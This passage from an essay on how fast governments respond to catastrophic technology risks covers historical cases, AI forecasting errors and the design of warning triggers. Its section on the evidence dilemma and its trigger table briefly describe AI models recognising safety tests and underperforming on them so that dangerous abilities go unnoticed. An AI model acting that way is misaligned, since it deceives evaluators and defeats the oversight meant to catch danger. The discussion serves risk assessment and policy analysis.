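However, slowness blocks good rules along with bad ones. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a few years of avoidable harm. But muddling through is a form of trial and error, and like regulating after an accident, it fails when nobody could recover from the error. Thierer's argument is therefore persuasive for most consumer technologies but much less so for a pathogen that could kill billions.

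In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart called strong versions of the precautionary principle "conceptually unsound" and denied that uncertainty alone justifies regulation. But Stewart also wanted regulators to consider society's aversion to risks of large harm, and the value of learning more before allowing a risky activity. For an existential risk, both considerations could justify a great deal of caution.

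### When nobody wants to act

Other critics agree that governments do too little but blame interests and incentives. In their view, a government with faster procedures would still do nothing. Economic theory gives them some support. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, explained why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. The global case is similar to Beckstead and Ord's point that each country would rather leave the expense to others.

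From late 2019 into 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people concerned with AI or biotechnology for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several thought that only a disaster would bring reform. One, speaking shortly before Covid-19, feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only once it was too late.

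Many of the interviewees' explanations had little to do with slow procedures. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat emergencies as unpredictable. A civil servant said that officials at international bodies respond to the news cycle, their member states' instructions and rival agencies competing for the same budget. Another interviewee pointed out that a country with strict rules may drive companies elsewhere. Nathan and Hyams compared the problem to climate change, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science without acting decisively, a reluctance that faster procedures would not have cured.

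The distinction matters for shortening the response lag. In the invented example at the start, deciding took 9 months and the response came 6 months late. If the leaders spent 7 of those months unwilling to act and only 2 on procedure, halving the time for procedure would save one month, and the response would still be 5 months late. The Patriot Act fits this account well. Once American leaders wanted a law, their supposedly slow legislature passed it in only 45 days.

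Not all the interviews support this diagnosis. One former government researcher thought limited "bandwidth" might matter as much as incentives, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Nathan and Hyams concluded that governments sometimes neglect catastrophic risks almost by accident, because nobody has time to think about them. Another interviewee persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of one such risk. The member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared about it, but no powerful interest opposed the change, and a little attention was enough to get it made.

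The researchers interviewed sixteen people found through their own contacts, and a sample like that cannot show which explanation is more common. The interviews also took place before most governments faced hard choices about AI, so what governments did in 2025 and 2026 is a better test of whether they lacked the will or the ability to act.

Will and speed probably also affect each other. A minister who expects to leave office in two years has little reason to start work on a measure that takes effect in three, since a successor will get the credit. If the measure could take effect in one year, the minister might want to start. Faster implementation could then shorten the months of reluctance, even though it doesn't directly change anyone's mind about the danger.

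## How long responses have taken in the past

The 30-month response lag in the running example is an invented figure. Real lags vary from weeks to decades. Six cases, none of them about general-purpose AI, give some idea of why. In each case, the lag starts when someone with relevant knowledge first warned the public or a government of the danger that people later tried to control. It ends with the first measure that most of the people concerned accepted, and the date that measure took effect is listed separately. Other starting dates would be reasonable, and in some cases they would change the lag by decades.

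### The atomic bomb

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw at once that this might make a bomb possible, and in February 1939 he asked colleagues abroad to keep their results secret. Only a few laboratories needed to agree, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and that spring published evidence that a chain reaction could work.

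Niels Bohr's letter to Roosevelt in July 1944 is a better starting point for measuring how long a countermeasure to the atomic bomb took than Einstein's letter of August 1939, which warned of the bomb but led to a weapons project. Bohr, a Danish physicist, wrote that without an agreement on control, any advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his advice that September and agreed to have him watched.

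The first real attempt to control nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima, in June 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would run all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. A UN commission approved the plan in December, about six months after Baruch presented it, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, five years after Bohr's warning.

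Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in July 1968, 24 years after that warning, and it came into force in March 1970. Deciding was by far the longest stage. The arms race continued after the treaty, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped to limit the number, though alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged other countries.

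### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who had chaired a conference where researchers raised the problem, described it in a letter to the journal *Science* in September 1973. Ten months later, in July 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did so immediately.

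About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health then took 16 months to turn this agreement into detailed guidelines, issued in June 1976. Implementation was the longest stage, but the delay did little harm because the most worrying experiments remained on hold. The agency needed no new law because it funded much of the research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke the rules.

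The organisers had made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. Hardly any businesses depended on the technique yet, so a delay slowed researchers down but affected few other people.

Later experiments suggested that the dangers were much smaller than the scientists had feared, and the agency began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. This celebrated fast response may therefore have been prompted by something close to a false alarm. If it was a mistake, it did little harm because the pause was temporary and officials could easily revise the guidelines, which is the kind of flexibility Collingridge favored.

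### The ozone layer

Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than 40 years, first as refrigerants and later as spray-can propellants, before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about them in June 1974. They argued that CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys the ozone protecting life from ultraviolet radiation.

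The United States banned most CFC spray cans in late 1978, just over four years later. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other propellants, which were often cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to seem unlikely.

In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The following year DuPont said it could have CFC substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years and 3 months after the first warning, and it came into force in January 1989.

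At first the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. But it included a way to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without asking every country to ratify a new treaty. Governments soon used it, and by 1996 the rich countries had almost entirely phased out CFCs. The later decisions were much faster than the first because the procedure for making them already existed.

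The longest stage is the ozone layer's recovery, which no government can hurry. CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066, some 92 years after the warning. People have to act long before such lasting damage becomes intolerable, because it will continue for decades after they stop causing it.

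### A week's delay in the first Covid-19 lockdown

The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The British government imposed its first mandatory lockdown 53 days later, on 23 March. Heather Hallett, the chair of the public inquiry into the government's response, called February a "lost month", according to Firstpost's *23,000 lives could have been saved*.

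Going by the dates in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, assessment took 43 of those 53 days and the decision took ten. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. On 16 March ministers advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and a week later they made a lockdown compulsory. The Inquiry blamed a lack of urgency, but also limited testing, which meant that officials could not see how far the virus had spread.

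The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that ministers should have locked down a week earlier, and that doing so would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The estimate came from an Imperial College London computer model described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model simulated how infection moves through each age group, care home and hospital. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, virus tests and antibody surveys, allowing the trend in transmission to change on the dates of important policy changes. They then changed the lockdown date in the model and ran the simulation again.

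| Date of the lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | not compared |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved the deaths, while locking down a week later would have nearly tripled them. Estimates of the deaths prevented by the earlier lockdown range from about 10,000 to 33,000.

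In February 2026 Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the Inquiry had presented the 23,000 figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it objected to the claim that modelling had "established" the number, since every model depends on assumptions. Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence, confirmed to the regulator that the model had brought forward both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown by a week. The figure is therefore an estimate for both changes together, but the Inquiry's summary had attributed it to the lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite. He also replied that the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the finding on timing drew on all the evidence, not on one model.

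Some statisticians doubt that the lockdown turned the epidemic around. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, used daily deaths to estimate when people had been infected. Fatal cases typically ended in death about 23 days after infection, though the interval varied widely, so deaths in April show when infections peaked in March. By this method, infections in England were already falling before 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun put the peak slightly earlier. In the Imperial model, by contrast, infections surge until the eve of the lockdown.

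Even if Wood and colleagues are right, delay could still have been very harmful, because the critical week would have been the one before the voluntary measures. A stronger reason to doubt the 23,000 figure is that people may have stayed at home because the news frightened them, whatever ministers advised. Ministers could not have brought that fear forward by a week.

Wood and colleagues also argue that the restrictions cost too much for the benefit they brought. Even if the restrictions saved three million years of life at a cost of £1 trillion, each year cost more than ten times what Britain's health service normally considers worth paying. They acknowledge that the £1 trillion includes some economic damage the virus would have caused anyway. Acting sooner might also have lowered the cost. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a separate model and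 found that introducing all the measures a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35 and prevented 34,000 deaths.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that on 12 December 2024, 38 prominent scientists called for a halt to work on creating such bacteria and published a 299-page technical report on the danger.

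Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they do not believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. As with recombinant DNA, the people best able to create the danger agreed to stop. They gave up little by pausing, because they could go on studying individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

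Official bodies have followed, mostly with advice. The environmental news site ECOticias reported that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders said they would not pay for work to create mirror organisms. In February 2026 the WHO published guidance explaining why a self-replicating mirror organism could cause catastrophic harm. A month later, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing" because laboratories had already built several of the parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

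The United States has taken the firmest measure so far. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, forbids federal funding for the riskiest biological research unless the benefits are in proportion to the risks. CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, notes that the policy covers the creation of mirror organisms but does not ban all privately funded work of this kind. One large funder therefore acted within two years of the warning, but there is no binding international ban, and the deciding stage is unfinished.

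There may be enough time to agree on a treaty before mirror life is possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that, according to some scientists, it is more than ten years away. But a treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in early 2038, and an estimate of "more than ten years" does not guarantee that mirror life will take that long. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments. That order makes sense if the voluntary pause holds while governments negotiate, but it would be risky if governments concluded from the pause that nothing more was needed.

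### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a ban in a November 2012 report. That same month, the United States issued a policy that generally prohibited such weapons for five to ten years, with some loopholes, according to the clinic's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*. In April 2013 a UN expert, Christof Heyns, asked all countries to halt development. Countries discussed his report on 30 May, the first time any international forum had taken up the subject, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

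The talks then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia held up the annual meeting in November 2024 by refusing to adopt the rules of procedure, as described in Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the members scheduled two sessions of expert talks for 2026, a total of ten working days.

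In September 2026 the experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons finished three years of work with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls "significantly watered down". On 21 November governments gave them two more years, until the end of 2028, to draft international rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments put off deciding whether the rules will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

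Governments discussed autonomous weapons for more than 13 years before agreeing in November to start drafting rules. The convention's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, took three years to come into force after governments adopted it in 2003. On the same schedule, binding rules on autonomous weapons would take effect at the end of 2031 at the earliest, more than 18 years after Heyns's report. Human Rights Watch cites a growing number of reports that armies are already using such weapons. The UN and the Red Cross warned in August that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that regulation was falling further behind, according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

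### The intervals compared

| Case | First serious warning | Decision | Warning to decision | Effect | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1944 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 24 years | In force March 1970 | Deciding |
| Recombinant DNA | September 1973 | Voluntary pause, July 1974 | 10 months | Pause immediate, guidelines June 1976 | Implementing |
| Ozone layer | June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | In force January 1989, Antarctic recovery around 2066 | Taking effect |
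| Covid-19 in the UK | January 2020 | Lockdown, March 2020 | 53 days | Deaths falling by mid-April 2020 | Assessing |
| Mirror bacteria | December 2024 | US limits on federal funding, by late 2026 | Under 2 years | No binding international ban yet | Deciding |
| Autonomous weapons | April 2013 | Agreement to draft rules, November 2026 | 13 years 7 months | None yet | Deciding |

Three of the six intervals are under two years, and the other three are over thirteen. The faster responses came where one government, one funding agency or a small group of scientists could act alone, while the slower ones required rival countries to agree. The United States issued a policy on autonomous weapons in the same month as the campaigners' report, then spent years in a forum that could not produce one.

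Cheap substitutes also seem to speed up responses. The ozone case is the best evidence, because one country responded to the same scientific warning at different speeds for different uses of CFCs. It banned CFC spray cans within about four years, but further controls waited until industry expected to have alternatives. An early warning may speed up responses for a similar reason. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria before anyone sold a product that depended on either, whereas by 1974 CFCs were in kitchens across the industrial world.

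Neither an early warning nor a small number of participants was enough to control weapons. Bohr wrote a year before the first nuclear test, when only a few countries could hope to build a bomb, and the main disagreement in 1946 was between two governments. They struggled to agree because each wanted the weapon or feared being without it. Delegates also have quick procedures available, since they can finish a meeting in 31 minutes. These cases support the critics who blame interests more than slowness, while Covid-19 supports those who would invest in earlier detection and better testing.

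The conditions that helped biologists may also be disappearing. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) point out that benchtop machines let laboratories print their own DNA without ordering it from a company that might check what it is for. A voluntary pause is much harder to arrange and trust when thousands of people could break it unnoticed.

A fast response can still come too late. Britain's lockdown has the shortest interval in the table, but the Inquiry judged it a week too late because infections had been multiplying within days. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years, yet its time margin was probably better, since it came early enough to prevent far greater damage to the ozone layer.

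### Why six cases cannot settle the question

These six cases are famous because something dramatic happened or because a response succeeded. Examples chosen that way can suggest explanations but cannot test them. Each case also combines several features that might explain the response. Recombinant DNA had few participants, an early warning and little money at stake, so nobody can tell from that case which of these made the pause possible.

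The starting dates are also debatable. The Biologist traces a warning about mirror life back to 1992, which would lengthen the response time from under two years to more than thirty. Boyd and Wilson note that researchers called coronaviruses a "time bomb" after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Counting from then, Britain had about 17 years to prepare instead of 53 days. A sceptic could reply that vague early warnings are common and officials cannot act on all of them.

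Most of the six examples also fall short of existential risk. Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not endanger humanity's survival, and today's autonomous weapons seem unlikely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear war and mirror bacteria come closest. Governments might move faster when everyone's survival is at stake, or more slowly because the danger is harder to believe, and these examples provide little evidence about which is more likely.

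Researchers could get better evidence by listing every serious warning about a new technology that appeared in certain journals and government reports over, say, 50 years, without first checking what became of it. They would decide in advance how to date each stage, and have two people apply the rules separately. They would also have to include undecided cases. Suppose governments settle four cases after 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, and two more remain open after 13. The settled cases average 2.5 years, but the average for all six will be at least 6. Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods would work here.

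The list would also have to include warnings that proved false. Suppose that 20 of 100 warnings are about real dangers, and that governments act promptly on 10 of those and on 5 of the false warnings. A historian who studies only the 20 real dangers will conclude that governments are far too slow. If a reform made governments act promptly on 18 of the real dangers and 40 of the false warnings, they would catch 8 more dangers but take 35 more needless measures. That might be well worth it for threats to human survival but not for food additives, and nobody can count the needless measures without studying the 80 false warnings.

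False alarms may be rarer than critics of precaution suppose. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be real ones. Because they looked only at cases that someone had already called false alarms, their results do not show how often warnings in general turn out to be wrong. Estimating that would require following up forgotten warnings as well.

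## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

Nobody can start responding to a danger until there is some sign of it, so all four views of the problem depend on when that sign appears. Faster institutions can make good use of a warning that comes years ahead. If it comes only weeks ahead, people must already have done most of the work or slowed the technology. Critics of haste need the warning to be clear as well as early, because a government gains nothing by waiting for better evidence if that evidence arrives at the same time as the harm.

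### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after their 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It mainly aims to help policymakers with the **evidence dilemma**, the choice between acting too soon and waiting too long. AI systems quickly become more capable, but evidence about their risks is slow to collect and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures.

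Some of the delay comes from the science. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Companies know more than outsiders but keep much of it private, and their internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell.

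Policy is also slow. A major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Such rules made sense while developers improved models mainly by training larger ones. Developers have since found that a model also does better when it uses more computation while answering, which is called inference-time scaling. A model below the threshold might therefore outperform one above it, and training computation would no longer be a good guide to what a model can do.

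A United Nations panel of 40 scientists described a similar problem in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). When the UN released the report, it said that governments were making important decisions with "rapidly changing, often conflicting sources of evidence". According to IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel.

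In remarks that the United Nations (2026) published for the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", arguing that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have. The panel works on a yearly cycle. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's next report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. In the ten months between the two meetings, the length of task that AI can complete would grow threefold at METR's slowest doubling time and tenfold at its fastest.

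### Eighteen months of forecasts

Governments could avoid much of the dilemma if forecasters could tell them what was coming. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Some were his own, from a March 2025 article and from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August. Others came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events.

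| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32 percent (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
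| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, even though he was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have made fairly good forecasts.

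The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread low scores. A rise from 2 percent to 4 percent on a test is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10 percent is to 20 percent, but he had expected something closer to 12 percent.

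This exercise is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and assessed them himself. Only five were formal forecasts that he could score. Three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two cases he predicted slower progress than occurred. The measures also tend to rise together, so a single unexpected acceleration can look like several separate forecasting failures. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. He was also probably too optimistic about revenue.

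Another group of forecasters did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which people predicted test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two others. Their one large error was to underestimate the score on Cybench by 20 percentage points. Cybench tests hacking ability, which is important to forecast accurately for early warning of danger.

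Asking better-qualified people may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on short-run questions. Both beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. People are also far too sure of their answers. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers to forecast various AI developments by giving ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the outcome. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

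### Plans built on a consensus date

These errors are large enough to ruin a plan. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath in 16 months, a bolder forecast than most, but it took at most four. Suppose a government had trusted that forecast and started work that month on a countermeasure that would take 12 months and was needed by the time AI reached that score. It would have expected to finish four months early but, even with no other mistakes, would have finished at least eight months late.

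Ord argued that even an accurate median is a poor date to plan around. Suppose experts give a danger an even chance of arriving within ten years and a 10 percent chance of arriving within three. A government that needs 30 months to respond could wait seven and a half years if it planned for the median. To be ready in nine cases out of ten, it would have to start within six months, or now if its experts are as overconfident as Carlini's readers.

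AI forecasts are not necessarily all too slow. Forecasters learn from their mistakes, and Todd reports that his predictions improved after he corrected them at the end of 2025. Someone who now moved every predicted date earlier might expect progress too soon.

Todd's comparison also shows that the choice of indicator matters. AI test scores ran years ahead of expectations while output and employment hardly moved. A finance ministry that relied on economic statistics would have seen little sign of change while AI went from struggling with hard mathematics to solving important open problems. Such statistics may be adequate for judging the danger of mass unemployment, which depends on how widely businesses use AI, but they are useless as a warning of a cyberattack, which may need only one capable system.

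### Triggers

If nobody can predict the date, people can agree in advance on what they will do when they observe a particular condition, called a **trigger**. Much of the assessing and deciding then happens beforehand. In the invented example at the start, assessing and deciding took 15 of the 30 months, and implementing the measure and waiting for it to take effect took another nine. If officials had finished assessing and deciding in advance, they would need only those nine months once the trigger was met. They would be in time if it was met by month 15, but not if it was met at month 20.

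*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding early signs of major change in AI. The title refers to the birds that warned miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows between them to show which depend on which. The milestones to watch are those that unlock many others or that progress has to pass through. An early sign would give the public time to debate a technology before it is in use. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a similar purpose when they later criticised emergency powers.

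Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still could not do. They drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive. It suggested three abilities to watch:

- building abstract representations of the world and attaching symbols to them
- storing knowledge and reusing it flexibly
- reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as other people's intentions

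These are hard to use as triggers, because people could argue indefinitely about whether a system has "flexible memory".

In their other, more concrete example, they supposed that people who run online influence campaigns would name clumsy conversation as a major obstacle, since targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Better language skills would then be the sign to watch for. AI systems have since become fluent, and in experiments their writing can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Yet Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that the use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. Years after the sign appeared, nobody can say whether it was an early warning or a false alarm.

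Cremer and Whittlestone thought it better to monitor some signs that turn out to mean nothing than to miss an important one. They acknowledged that mapping the route to a technology might help people build it faster. They also pointed out that the method assumes a delay between a sign and the event it warns of, and that one breakthrough might bring the rest very quickly.

AI companies have gone further with **if-then commitments**, which specify an action as well as a condition. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice in this way. Acting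 when a danger cannot be ruled out, rather than waiting to confirm it, is a sensible way to deal with the evidence dilemma.

The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Most are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such practices work in reality. A company that judges its own models also has a commercial reason to conclude that they remain below the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed one of its own thresholds, but nobody is obliged to act on that view.

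### Would half the labour be soon enough?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking an intelligence explosion by the point at which AI does half the labour of machine learning researchers, which is more specific than most markers. The earlier example of research effort shows how much warning this might give. In that example, human effort began at 100 units and grew by 4 percent a year, while AI effort began at one unit and grew 25-fold a year. Suppose a response must take effect before AI does 90 percent of the work.

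| AI's share of the work at the trigger | Month reached | Time left (months) | Time margin with a 9-month response | Time margin with a 30-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | 26 | +17 | −4 |
| 10 percent | 9 | 17 | +8 | −13 |
| 50 percent | 17 | 8 | −1 | −22 |

In this example, governments that wait until AI does half the labour start slightly too late, even if they have settled everything beforehand. Starting at 10 percent would give these prepared governments enough time. Unprepared governments would be late even if they started at 1 percent, a share that few people would find alarming. When growth is this rapid, starting early looks premature until shortly before it is too late.

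Measuring the share of labour would take up some of the remaining time. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, almost a third of the eight months in the last row. Half the labour could mean half the hours, half the cost or half the useful results, and a company might reach these at different times.

### What makes a good trigger

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, triggers that automatically halt trading when the market moves too violently. Computers trade faster than any human could react, so the exchange decides in advance when to stop them. Sandberg used this example to explain what a good trigger needs. Its condition should be sufficient, meaning that there is a reason to stop whenever it occurs, or the system will produce false alarms. It should also be necessary, meaning that no danger arises without it, or the system will miss some cases. Finally, it should measure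 the right thing. The volume and value of trades are sensible to monitor, but the first sign of a crisis may be that prices begin to move together.

No trigger for AI comes close to passing all three parts of the test.

| Trigger | A false alarm | A miss | When people learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | A large but harmless model | A smaller model that spends longer on each answer | Before training |
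| Tests of dangerous abilities | A model that does well in the test but fails in practice | A model that recognises the test and underperforms | Before release |
| AI does half the research labour | AI takes over routine work without speeding up discovery | AI supplies a few decisive ideas but little labour | Once research is accelerating |
| A serious accident | A freak event that will not recur | A first accident that nobody survives | After the harm |

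The triggers that measure danger most directly tend to come latest. Computation is easy to count before a model exists, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do. An accident is clear evidence of danger, but it may come too late. It therefore makes sense to combine several triggers, using the early ones to decide which models to examine closely and the later ones to decide what to forbid.

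Sandberg also warned that circuit breakers can create a false sense of security, since they stop only events someone described beforehand. Officials with a list of triggers may stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Even an accurate alarm will usually be wrong if real danger is rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a technology becomes dangerous. An alarm detects 90 percent of real dangers, and in a year without danger it has a 10 percent chance of sounding anyway. In 1,000 such years there would be 20 real dangers, and the alarm would catch 18 of them. It would also sound in 98 of the 980 safe years. The chance that any one alarm is right is

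18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16 percent

or about one in six. It would sound roughly once every nine years, and there is a 43 percent chance that the first five alarms would all be false. By then a government might well have switched it off.

An alarm that is right one time in six can still be worth acting on. It raises the probability of danger from 2 percent to 16 percent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2 percent. In the earlier example of waiting for evidence, people could spend 20 to prevent a loss of 1,000. With a 16 percent chance of danger, the expected loss is about 155, so they should spend the 20. If the only remedy were to shut down an industry at a cost of 200, one alarm would not be enough to justify it. If the possible loss were 100,000, one alarm would justify even the shutdown.

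People can also look for confirmation of an alarm before they act. The table compares acting on one alarm, acting only when two independent alarms agree, and acting on a stricter alarm that detects 60 percent of dangers and sounds falsely 1 percent of the time.

| Rule for acting | Chance that the danger is real | Real dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 16 percent | 90 percent |
| Two independent alarms agree | 62 percent | 81 percent |
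| One stricter alarm | 55 percent | 60 percent |

Requiring two alarms does better than the stricter alarm on both counts, but only if the two are independent. Two tests may well fail together if the same model can recognise both. Waiting for confirmation also takes time. A reasonable compromise is to take minor, reversible steps at the first alarm, such as delaying a release or sending in inspectors, and to save major measures for the second.

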